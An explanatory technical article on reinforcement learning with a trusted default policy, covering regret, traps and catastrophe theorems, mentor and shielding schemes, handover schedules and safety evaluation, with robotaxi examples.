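# Reinforcement Learning with a Safe Default Policy: Avoiding Catastrophe and Its Cost in Reward

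## Why would a learning agent need a safe default policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Most such agents explore freely, but some fall back on a default policy, a rule for choosing actions that their designers already trust, and act on their own judgment only where that seems safe. The default may be a human expert, an engineered controller with a good record, or a cautious earlier version of the agent. Designers use this approach where one mistake can do permanent damage, such as in surgery or driving. However, an agent that relies on its default misses out on reward it could have earned, learns more slowly, or takes up its supervisor's time.

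### Rewards, exploration and regret

A delivery robot's state is whatever describes its current situation, such as its position and battery charge. Its actions are the movements it can make, and its reward might be one point per parcel. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Theorists usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A bandit, named after slot machines, is a simpler problem in which the action affects the reward but not the next state.

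The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This discount factor gives the agent a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps.

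A new agent doesn't know which actions yield high rewards, so it has to explore. One standard method is optimism, in which the agent adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and takes the action with the highest total. In the simple bandit that Murphy works through, the bonus is c/√N, where c is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. After four trials the bonus is half what it was after one. An action the agent has never tried gets the largest bonus, so the agent eventually tries everything.

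Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. It is the reward that a reference policy, usually the best possible one, would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. Researchers look for algorithms whose regret is sublinear in the number of steps T, so that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero. If regret equals √T, for example, the agent has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 points after a million (0.001 per step). If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per step stays the same however long the agent trains. Judging an agent this way assumes that it can recover from its early mistakes.

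### Catastrophes and traps

A catastrophe is a harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach high reward, such as the bottom of a lift shaft for a delivery robot. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as a state that forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. The two ideas overlap, but a catastrophe need not involve a trap. If the robot injures a bystander and goes on delivering parcels, it has caused a catastrophe, but its rewards will be unaffected unless the reward function penalises injuries.

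In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats catastrophe separately from reward throughout. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle, such as a human quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. During training, before its first real action, the agent may consult the oracle even about invented transcripts. It may not consult the oracle while acting, because nobody has time to review each move. A single catastrophic transcript in the real environment counts as complete failure.

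Two numbers then describe an algorithm: its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no such failure occurs. The agent now has to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

In theory, unlimited use of the oracle makes the problem simple to solve. Before each episode, one could run the agent in every possible environment and, whenever a transcript is catastrophic, train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and start again. This process converges for any competent learner, but the search is exponentially large, and Christiano treats practical algorithms as an open problem.

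The formulation also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, called this "somewhat strong" in the comments on Christiano's post. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would condemn, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does, so no policy is safe. A commenter named rmoehn replied that the oracle also sees actions, and that the post counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on plausible observations. Shah answered that the method then prevents only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen.

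Shah seems right about this, and the point also applies to default policies. Nobody can supply a default that is safe in every conceivable world, so the best a designer can do is supply one that makes no knowably disastrous decision in the worlds they consider plausible.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent without a trusted policy is much worse off. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the standard example in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. An agent has two available actions and is in one of two possible worlds. In one world, choosing action 0 first brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while choosing action 1 first brings a reward of 0 at every step. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. The agent has no way to tell which world it is in before it chooses.

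Whatever the agent picks, it earns T points in one world and none in the other. Randomising does not help, because if the agent picks action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is pT in the first world and (1 − p)T in the second, and the larger of these is at least T/2. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both worlds. More computing power would make no difference, because the agent would still not know which world it is in.

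An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, and use it to explain why every regret guarantee for MDPs depends on some further assumption.

Hutter responded by weakening the standard, and the later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* keeps both this change and the example. The weaker standard compares each decision with the best one available in the agent's current situation, so the fatal first move counts as one error instead of T lost points. Hutter considered this fairer because the agent lacked the information to choose correctly. It is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it is little use to the robot's owner, since the fatal move still loses the T points.

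Suppose the agent also has a third action, a default that reliably gives a reward of 0.5 per step. If each unknown action is equally likely to be the good one, gambling on either also has an expected reward of 0.5 per step, so an agent that maximises only expected reward has no reason to prefer the default. But half of the agents that gamble never receive any reward again. Deferring, which means letting the default policy choose the current action, removes that possibility. An agent that always defers earns 0.5T points less than an agent that knew which action led to heaven, and the same as the default policy. Whether the cautious agent counts as a success therefore depends on the reference policy in the definition of regret.

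A safe default lets an agent avoid a risky action, but using it doesn't reveal whether that action would have been safe. Liaw and Plaut prove a version of this for an agent that sees a new input on each round. The agent can abstain, for a sure reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 and may be arbitrarily negative. Suppose that every input lies at distance T from the only input where committing is known to be better than abstaining. Committing might then earn 1 on every round, or it might lose an amount proportional to T in a single round, and abstaining gives no evidence either way. An agent that always abstains forgoes up to T points over T rounds, while one that commits even once may lose a comparable amount, so regret grows linearly in T in both cases.

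To avoid this problem, the agent needs information from prior knowledge, from similarities between new situations and familiar ones, or from a mentor. A mentor is a default policy, such as a human, that the agent can consult but cannot compute.

### What resets and reachability assume away

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes this problem by assumption. Many results concern agents that learn in episodes, with the environment returning to its starting state after each one. A robot that falls down a lift shaft in episode 12 starts episode 13 back at the depot. Over a thousand equal episodes, the fall reduces the total reward by at most a thousandth. Video games do reset this way, so free exploration does no harm there. Simulators can be reset too, but Kosoy points out that a simulator may leave out intricacies of the physical world that matter once the agent leaves it.

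Other results assume ergodicity, which means that from any state the agent can eventually reach any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a weaker condition is enough for some purposes, namely that from every state the agent can reach the group of states in which the best policy settles. An environment with a fatal state doesn't meet even this condition, because the agent cannot leave that state.

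Kosoy observes that algorithms with sublinear episodic regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their regret can stay sublinear because each trap loses them little reward when the next episode starts afresh.

### The destroyed-or-incapacitated theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that strong asymptotic optimality, a natural goal less demanding than low regret, does not protect the agent from catastrophe. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current situation, with probability 1. (An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.) An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets this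 definition if it makes the best of its situation.

Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. The theorem relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. The assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, so the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes any given event happen or ends up where the event is inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed small probability.

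If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, always has some means of destroying itself.

The core of the proof is a lemma that such an agent tries everything. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent tries a certain course of action only seven times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth try and gives the maximum reward forever afterward. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the eighth try in the second one either. Its value there stays below the maximum, by the No Heaven Assumption, although an eighth try would have raised it to the maximum. This contradicts the agent's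 optimality in every computable environment, and the same argument rules out any other finite number of tries.

If destruction remains accessible, some course of action causes it with probability at least ε each time, and the agent keeps trying that course of action along with the others. The chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7% after 500 tries, and it approaches zero as n grows.

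The theorem does not establish when any of this would happen, and it covers only agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. It does not apply if the designer can rule out most of those environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time, so relaxing the goal that far does not help much.

An agent can also avoid catastrophe by no longer exploring, but it then loses reward. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by Bayes' rule, may do this. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a small Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and gives 1 from then on. At first the agent assigns a 25% chance to action 1 giving 1 immediately, and trying it once is worth 0.5875,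 compared with 0.5 for taking action 0. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to take action 0 forever. If action 1 starts to give 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out, and it loses half of the available reward at every step from then on. Mentee, the agent the same paper proposes instead, explores only by deferring to a mentor.

### Small risks over many steps

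An agent can be dangerous without trying everything, because small risks accumulate over many steps. Plaut and colleagues write the chance of getting through a run without catastrophe as the chance of avoiding it at the first step, times the chance of avoiding it at the second step given that nothing went wrong at the first, and so on. If each of these chances is 0.9999, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

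| Safety at each step | Survival over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Any fixed level of safety per step fails over a long enough run, so the risk at each step has to fall as the run gets longer. When catastrophe is the concern, Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total shortfall in safety relative to its mentor, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the run length T grows.

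Discounting can make an agent nearly indifferent to such risks. If a robot earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 and never breaks, its expected return is 100. A 0.01% chance of breaking at each step, and earning nothing afterwards, lowers that only to about 99. A shortcut that carries this risk but earns 2% more per step has an expected return of about 101, so an agent that maximises discounted reward takes it, even though it then has a 63% chance of breaking within 10,000 steps. Since the shortcut is the better choice under the agent's objective, protection has to come from something else, such as a longer horizon, a separate limit on risk or a default policy.

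### Four design choices

A designer who adds a default must first choose one. Doing nothing takes the fewest resources, and it works where standing still is harmless. A human mentor can handle more situations but takes more resources. The default need not be good at the task. Cohen and colleagues do not require their mentor to be near optimal, but they do want one who can be trusted not to cause the harm in question, which means a pilot for a flying task and a surgeon for an operation.

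The switching rule determines at each step whether the agent follows the default or its learned policy, which is its own rule for choosing actions and improves with experience. These tests vary widely in the literature that Cohen and colleagues survey. Some agents ask for help when no familiar state resembles the current one, others when a reward below some threshold is likely, and in some systems a mentor steps in at will. A test that is too strict wastes reward or the mentor's time by using the default in situations the agent could have handled, while one that is too lax lets the agent act where it should not.

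How quickly to hand control from one policy to the other is a separate decision. It arises within a single run, when the default has dealt with a difficulty and the learned policy could resume, and over the whole course of training. A quick handover reduces supervision but leaves the agent with less evidence about what is safe. A slow handover requires more supervision, though not necessarily forever. Plaut and colleagues prove that even in irreversible environments, requests for help can become rare while the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's.

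The remaining choice is what the learned policy optimises. It may maximise reward alone and leave safety to the switching rule. It may work in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which tracks cost separately from reward and requires the expected total cost to stay within a safety budget, B. Or it may use pessimism, choosing actions by a worst-case or deliberately lowered estimate of their value, which reverses the optimism bonus described above. This choice affects the others. For example, a pessimistic agent seldom attempts anything a switching rule would need to stop, so the rule can be looser, but the agent also passes up some safe actions.

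## What makes a default policy safe enough?

A default policy has to be safer than the agent's own judgment whenever the agent uses it. Designers can use inaction, a human, a hand-built controller, or a policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. Each is safe only within limits, which the designer needs to know in advance.

### Where a default can come from

Doing nothing is safe for a warehouse robot that can wait in an aisle for help, but a car that stops on a busy road becomes an obstacle. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo said it could not keep up with these requests, according to Smart Cities Dive. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped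 in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The driving software could evidently cope with the conditions, and the weak point was the fallback, which was to stop. Stopping also does more harm when many cars do it at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo responded to the outage with an update that lets its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", so they now depend less on the default.

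A human can judge situations that no designer foresaw, but needs time, attention and a means of control. Waymo's remote assistants guide a car when it sends a request, but do not drive it (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). After a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street with an ambulance behind it, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away (Axios, *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo*, 2026). Local officials said this did not significantly hinder the emergency response (The Texas Tribune, 2026). US Senator Edward Markey investigated remote operators and told the road-safety regulator that their standards and qualifications "vary widely" between companies (Markey, 2026).

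Engineers can often prove properties of a hand-built controller that nobody can prove of a neural network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a linear controller, which pushes the system back towards a balance point with a force proportional to how far it has strayed. The designer must supply a control invariant set, a region the system never leaves while the controller is running. A linear controller can balance a pole on a moving cart if the pole leans slightly, but may fail if the pole is already falling. The proof also depends on a model of the system, so a worn brake or a heavier load can invalidate the proof.

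A designer with enough recorded data can train a policy to copy it, which is called cloning. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tried this on 15 simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on unsafe behaviour such as speeding. Policies cloned from all the recorded runs exceeded the limit on 13 tasks. Policies cloned only from runs within the limit still exceeded it on three, and on one of these their unsafe behaviour averaged 36.8 against a limit of 20. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to copying errors and to the many "safe" runs that had only just stayed within the limit.

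Copying only safe runs also lowers reward. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, it cut the average cost from 36.9 to 12.6 but reduced the reward by 40%, from 17.5 to 10.4. Single runs can also exceed the budget even when the average is within it. Haroon and Fleming estimate that, across the fifteen tasks, a single run has about a 24% chance of exceeding its budget under policies cloned from safe runs. That may be tolerable for minor costs, but it is too high to call such a policy safe against catastrophe.

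A policy can crash thousands of times in a simulator without hurting anyone, but one that learns to be safe there may still be unsafe in the real world, because the two differ. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes training for the worst case within an assumed margin of error. This protects the agent only if the real world falls within that margin.

### What the main schemes assume

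Safety proofs make widely different assumptions about the default policy. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy assumes an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but the agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. They contrast this with two CMDP algorithms, by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), that start from a known policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, needs a default that meets the budget under every model of the environment the agent considers plausible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) requires the designer to supply a backup policy and a set of states from which it is safe.

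| Scheme | What the default must do | What else the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take an optimal action | The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses |
| CMDP algorithms of Liu and colleagues and of Stradi and colleagues | Keep expected cost below the budget B, with slack | Periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe |
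| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Keep expected cost within B under every plausible model | Resets, and a set of plausible models that includes the true one |
| Model predictive shielding | Stay safe from every state in a known set | A way to predict the next state |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Belong to a known class of policies that the agent can learn | Advice for one situation carries over to similar ones |

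Slack lets the agent explore. Suppose the budget is 20, the default's expected cost is 15, and an exploratory run has a cost of at most 115. The agent can then explore in one run out of 20, since 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 115 = 20. If the default's expected cost were 20, the agent could not do any exploratory run that might have a higher cost than the default.

Plaut and colleagues make the weakest assumption about the default policy's safety, so they guarantee the agent's safety only relative to the mentor's. If a careless mentor has only a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe during a run, an agent with the same chance has no regret. They also assume that the agent can learn the mentor's policy. For instance, the mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which the agent has to work out. The agent can learn this kind of rule if its inputs are somewhat random, but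 not if an adversary chooses each one exactly. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some restriction of this kind, even a mentor who is certain to avoid catastrophe is not enough, because in the worst case the agent either keeps asking for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

### Could any advisor avoid every trap?

Kosoy's assumption is the most demanding in the table. In an online discussion of her work, a commenter asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. Whether an action is catastrophic can depend on facts that only the agent has worked out, so the advisor would need to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world, to avoid every trap.

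Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem was real. She replied that an advisor may act sensibly when working alone, but can't see the reasoning behind the actions of an agent that imitates them, and so can't take over midway and continue the same plan. She suggested that the advisor keep a written "diary" of their reasoning. The agent would then imitate the diary-keeping too, and the advisor could read the agent's diary before taking over.

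The commenter still objected, giving the example of an agent that is building a nuclear reactor when the advisor does not know how reactors work. The agent could explain its plan in the diary, but then the proposal requires the agent to be transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy answered that designers would not need a separate technique for transparency, because an advisor would never build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that learns from the advisor would not do so either.

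This reply makes the advisor's task easier, because checking an explanation usually takes less knowledge than producing one. But the advisor still has to notice when an explanation is wrong or incomplete, and Kosoy offered the diary as an idea that needed formal analysis. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related scheme and calls its own assumption about the advisor "quite strong". It allows for "corrupt states", in which the advisor's behaviour stops being informative. That covers some of the cases that worried the commenter, but a designer still cannot take for granted that an advisor will be reliable in most states.

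### Safety from the states where the learner hands over

The half-built reactor is an extreme case of a common problem. A default that is safe from its usual starting states may be unsafe in states it would never reach by itself, and a learner that behaves differently from the default will reach such states.

In model predictive shielding, a state is recoverable if the backup policy can keep the system safe from there. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives the example of a state from which a moving robot can brake safely to a stop. The learner may act only if its action leads to another recoverable state. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that safety then follows by induction, because the system starts in a recoverable state and neither policy ever takes it to an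 unrecoverable one.

A cautious driver, for example, might never exceed 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a road with bends, where obstacles come into view 40 metres ahead. The driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v the car needs v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is 20 metres at the driver's usual speed. The driver will therefore never hit an obstacle that comes into view 40 metres ahead, however many times a tester repeats the drive.

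Suppose a learned policy drives the same road at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and hands over to the cautious driver when an obstacle appears. The car needs 87.5 metres to stop but has only 40. It covers 25 metres before the driver reacts, brakes over the remaining 15, and hits the obstacle at about 22 m/s (78 km/h). No driver with the same reactions and brakes could have stopped in time.

The designer has to limit the learner's speed to keep the default useful. The limit depends on how quickly the default can respond and on the worst road surface the designer considers plausible. The response may be slower at a handover because a person has to look up and take the wheel.

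| Time to respond at handover | Highest safe speed, dry road (braking at 5 m/s²) | Highest safe speed, wet road (braking at 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15.6 m/s | 12.8 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 10.0 m/s | 8.9 m/s |

If the cautious driver needs 1 second to take over on a dry road, the learner can go 56% faster than the driver would, but 38% slower than it would have chosen. Planning for a wet road reduces its speed by a further 18%. If the driver needs 3 seconds to take over, the learner can go no faster than the driver already did. A default policy that is slow to take over can therefore cancel the benefit of learning, even if it is perfectly safe when driving alone.

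For the same reason, assuming that a default meets a cost limit from its initial states is not enough, so Wendl and colleagues also assume a limit on its expected future cost from every other state.

### Estimating safety before deployment

A tester can run the default many times and count the catastrophes. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of n clean runs, meaning runs without a catastrophe, is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the tester can reject with 95% confidence any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest rate not rejected is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs show that the rate is below about 0.1% per run, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. At ten minutes per run, a single robot would need three weeks for the first test and 57 years for the second. If one catastrophe occurs during testing, the 0.1% bound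 takes about 4,750 runs instead of 3,000.

A rate of 0.1% is still not very reassuring, because small risks accumulate over many runs. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble later runs, but the states where the learner hands over control may be rare in the test runs. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 runs start in such states. If none of those 30 ends in catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate for those starts is 9.5%, almost a hundred times the 0.1% bound for all runs.

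*CORE-RL* (2026) covers varied conditions by running 10,000 test episodes for each combination of policy and disturbance. Its certificates put a lower bound on average performance and apply only within stated operating conditions. Even in a simulator, where episodes are easy to run, requiring statistical confidence rules out some policies that are probably safe enough. Haroon and Fleming's own method for selecting training data produced policies whose average cost was within the budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, but they could certify this in every repetition for only ten.

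When test runs are too dangerous or too slow, an evaluator can assess a new policy using records of runs under an old one. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return without running it. The method multiplies the return of each recorded run by a weight, then computes a lower bound on the average of these weighted returns. The weight is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old policy chose them. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* turns such bounds into a rule for releasing new policies. The user chooses a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy worse than that minimum is at most δ.

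The weights become extreme when the two policies differ. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random, and the new one picks the first action 90% of the time. Over ten decisions, the new policy takes the first action every time in 35% of runs, but the old one did so in only 1 in 1,024. Each such run in the records gets a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357, so the estimate for about a third of the new policy's behaviour may depend on one or two runs.

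*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) fills such gaps with synthetic runs from a generative model. For a given starting state, one of its methods averages the synthetic returns, uses real runs to estimate how far off those returns are likely to be, and puts an interval of that margin around the average. In tests on inventory management, robotics and medical treatment, the paper's intervals consistently contained the true values. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies high-confidence evaluation to buses with flexible routes. It learns a lower bound on performance from real operations data, trains a policy to maximize that bound, and certifies whether the policy is good enough to replace a baseline.

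Most of these bounds are on average return, which a rare catastrophe may barely lower. An evaluator who cares about catastrophes has to count them separately, and then has too little evidence, like the tester with 3,000 clean runs.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating a wide interval as a sign that the data cannot support a confident decision to deploy. It also notes that evaluating a policy requires records only of the situations that policy would encounter. This makes an established default easier to evaluate, because the records usually come from running the default itself. Every weight is then 1, so each recorded run counts as a full test run. But if the default has always driven at 10 m/s, there are no records of how it behaves at 25 m/s, so the designer needs a simulator or closed-track trials to evaluate handovers at that speed.

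## How fast may control pass from the default to the learned policy?

A safe default protects the agent only while the default is acting, but the learned policy has to take over at some point to improve on it. The designer can fix the pace of this handover in advance, for instance by cutting the default's share of control every few runs, or let the agent act alone only as far as its past results justify. A fixed schedule is simpler, but it hands over control even if the learned policy is still dangerous.

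### Averaging the two actions

When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or an engine's thrust, the two policies can share control by taking a weighted average. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, compute a robot's action as k times the default's action plus (1 − k) times the learner's. The weight k starts near 1 and falls towards 0. In their general method, k drops by a few per cent each time the robot reaches a target score. In one test on a simulated lunar lander, they instead cut k by 6% every four episodes. After 300 episodes, or 75 cuts, k was below 1%, since 0.94^75 is 0.0097.

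Each cut in the weight k changes the robot's behaviour abruptly wherever the two policies disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second network, the "pioneer", to reproduce the current blended behaviour at the next, lower weight, and swap it in when the cut is made. Without the pioneer, the lander's performance fell sharply once k dropped below 0.47, which this schedule reaches after about 50 episodes. With it, the average reward stayed above 200, the score that marks a successful landing. In a test with a weaker default, the default alone crashed in 54 of 300 episodes and the blend in 23, or about one in 13, which is still too many outside a simulator.

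Averaging has another problem that no schedule can fix, which is that the average of two safe actions may be unsafe. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The default would steer the car's centre 2 metres to the left of it and the learner 2 metres to the right, and the centre must pass at least 1.5 metres to either side to avoid a crash. With equal weights, the car hits the obstacle. With weight k on the default, the centre passes 4k − 2 metres to the left, so the car crashes for every k between 0.125 and 0.875. If both policies kept choosing these actions, the lander's schedule would keep k in that range for 124 episodes.

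In practice the learner would adapt, because its reward depends on the blended action. Zhang and colleagues also pull the learner towards the default's actions, less strongly as k falls. This makes dangerous departures from the default rarer at first but also delays useful ones.

Averaging is harmless when the safe actions form an unbroken range. If 2 and 4 units of insulin are both safe for a patient, 3 units should be too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) tested averaging on two simulated blood-glucose tasks of this kind, as well as on a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. Their default policy plans ahead with an estimated model of the system and avoids actions that the model predicts will lead outside safe limits.

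The default's weight here depends on the state. It starts near 1 everywhere, and training adjusts it to raise the estimated return. Frequently visited states influence the adjustment most, so the learned policy gains control in those states while the default keeps control elsewhere. This is more responsive than a fixed schedule, but training still sets the weight by estimated reward, with no separate test of safety.

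The method had no failures in the first 100 training episodes on any of the four tasks, in five repetitions of each. A standard learner that ignored safety averaged between 19 and 99 failures per 100 episodes, depending on the task. The method's final policy roughly matched that learner's return on the cart task and beat it on the other three. Still, by the 3/n rule for test runs without failures, 500 failure-free episodes on each task are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode.

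Tian and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the blend's return can differ from the default's. The bound is proportional to the learner's weight times the gap between the two actions, and it assumes that a small change in action has only a small effect on rewards and on the next state. The constant of proportionality is large: with 100 states, γ = 0.99 and the remaining constants set to 1, it is a million. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so they can differ by at most 200, and the bound is informative only when the weight times the gap is below 0.0002.

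A slow handover also doesn't help if the default policy is itself dangerous. When Tian and colleagues varied the simulated patient, failures appeared only when two of the patient's parameters were at most three-eighths of the values in the default's model. The default's misleading model caused all of these failures, and the system recovered once the learner had enough influence to correct for it.

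### Choosing one policy at random

Choosing one of the policies at random avoids the averaging problem. If the car follows the left-swerving policy with probability k and the right-swerving one otherwise, it misses the obstacle either way. The choice has to hold for the whole manoeuvre, because choosing again ten times a second would make the car weave towards the obstacle.

The risk of such a mixture is easy to bound. Let p_t be the probability that the learner controls step t, and let r_t be the highest chance that its action there causes a catastrophe, whatever has happened before. Suppose that the default never causes one, even from states where the learner has left it. Step t then adds at most p_t × r_t to the expected number of catastrophes, so over T steps

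expected catastrophes ≤ p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_T r_T.

The probability of at least one catastrophe is never more than the expected number, so the same bound applies to it.

In a complete handover, p_t approaches 1. The sum then stays finite only if the learner's risks also have a finite sum, and approaching zero does not guarantee this. The table shows the bound for a learner with full control from the start.

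| Learner's risk at step t | Bound after 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/√t | 6.2 | 200 | Infinite |
| 0.1/t | 0.75 | 1.44 | Infinite |
| 0.1/t² | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A per-step risk of catastrophe that falls as 1/t is a borderline case. The sum of these risks grows slowly enough that it may be acceptable over a robot's working life, but it grows without limit. Testing alone cannot certify a faster decline, because n steps without a catastrophe only rule out per-step risks above about 3/n, and that bound shrinks only as 1/n.

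A slower handover reduces the total risk if the learner also learns while the default acts, because its risk then depends on all the steps so far. In that case, if the default runs alone for the first 1,000 steps, the bound after a million steps falls from 1.44 to 0.69 in the 1/t case, and from 0.16 to about 0.0001 in the 1/t² case. In exchange, the system earns only the default's level of reward for those 1,000 steps. But if the learner improves only through its own actions, its 500th action is equally risky whether it comes in the first week or the tenth, and a slow timetable only spreads the same risk over a longer period. The learner may also learn very little about a danger, such as a cliff edge, from a default that always keeps away from it.

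### Letting the default start each run

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the default control of the first h steps of each episode and the learner control of the rest. At first h is the full length of the episode. It shrinks whenever the combined policy reaches a performance threshold, so the learner practises the end of the task first and works backwards.

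The benefit is faster learning. A learner that explores at random may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if a lock opens only after 20 correct choices between two buttons, random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. Uchendu and colleagues prove that with a suitable default, the number of samples grows only polynomially. The default has to visit the states that the best policy visits, but it may choose the wrong actions there.

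The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C/√T, where T is the number of samples and C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the default does. If the default visits some state a tenth as often as the best policy does, C is at least 10, and the learner needs at least 100 times as many samples as with C = 1 for this bound to guarantee the same shortfall.

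In simulated grasping tests with only 20 demonstrations, the method picked up objects 91% of the time, compared with 33% for the best competing method. On the harder task of grasping one particular object, the success rates were 54% and 44%. With 20,000 demonstrations, the advantage almost disappeared. The rates were then 95% and 93% on the easier task, and 55% for both methods on the harder one.

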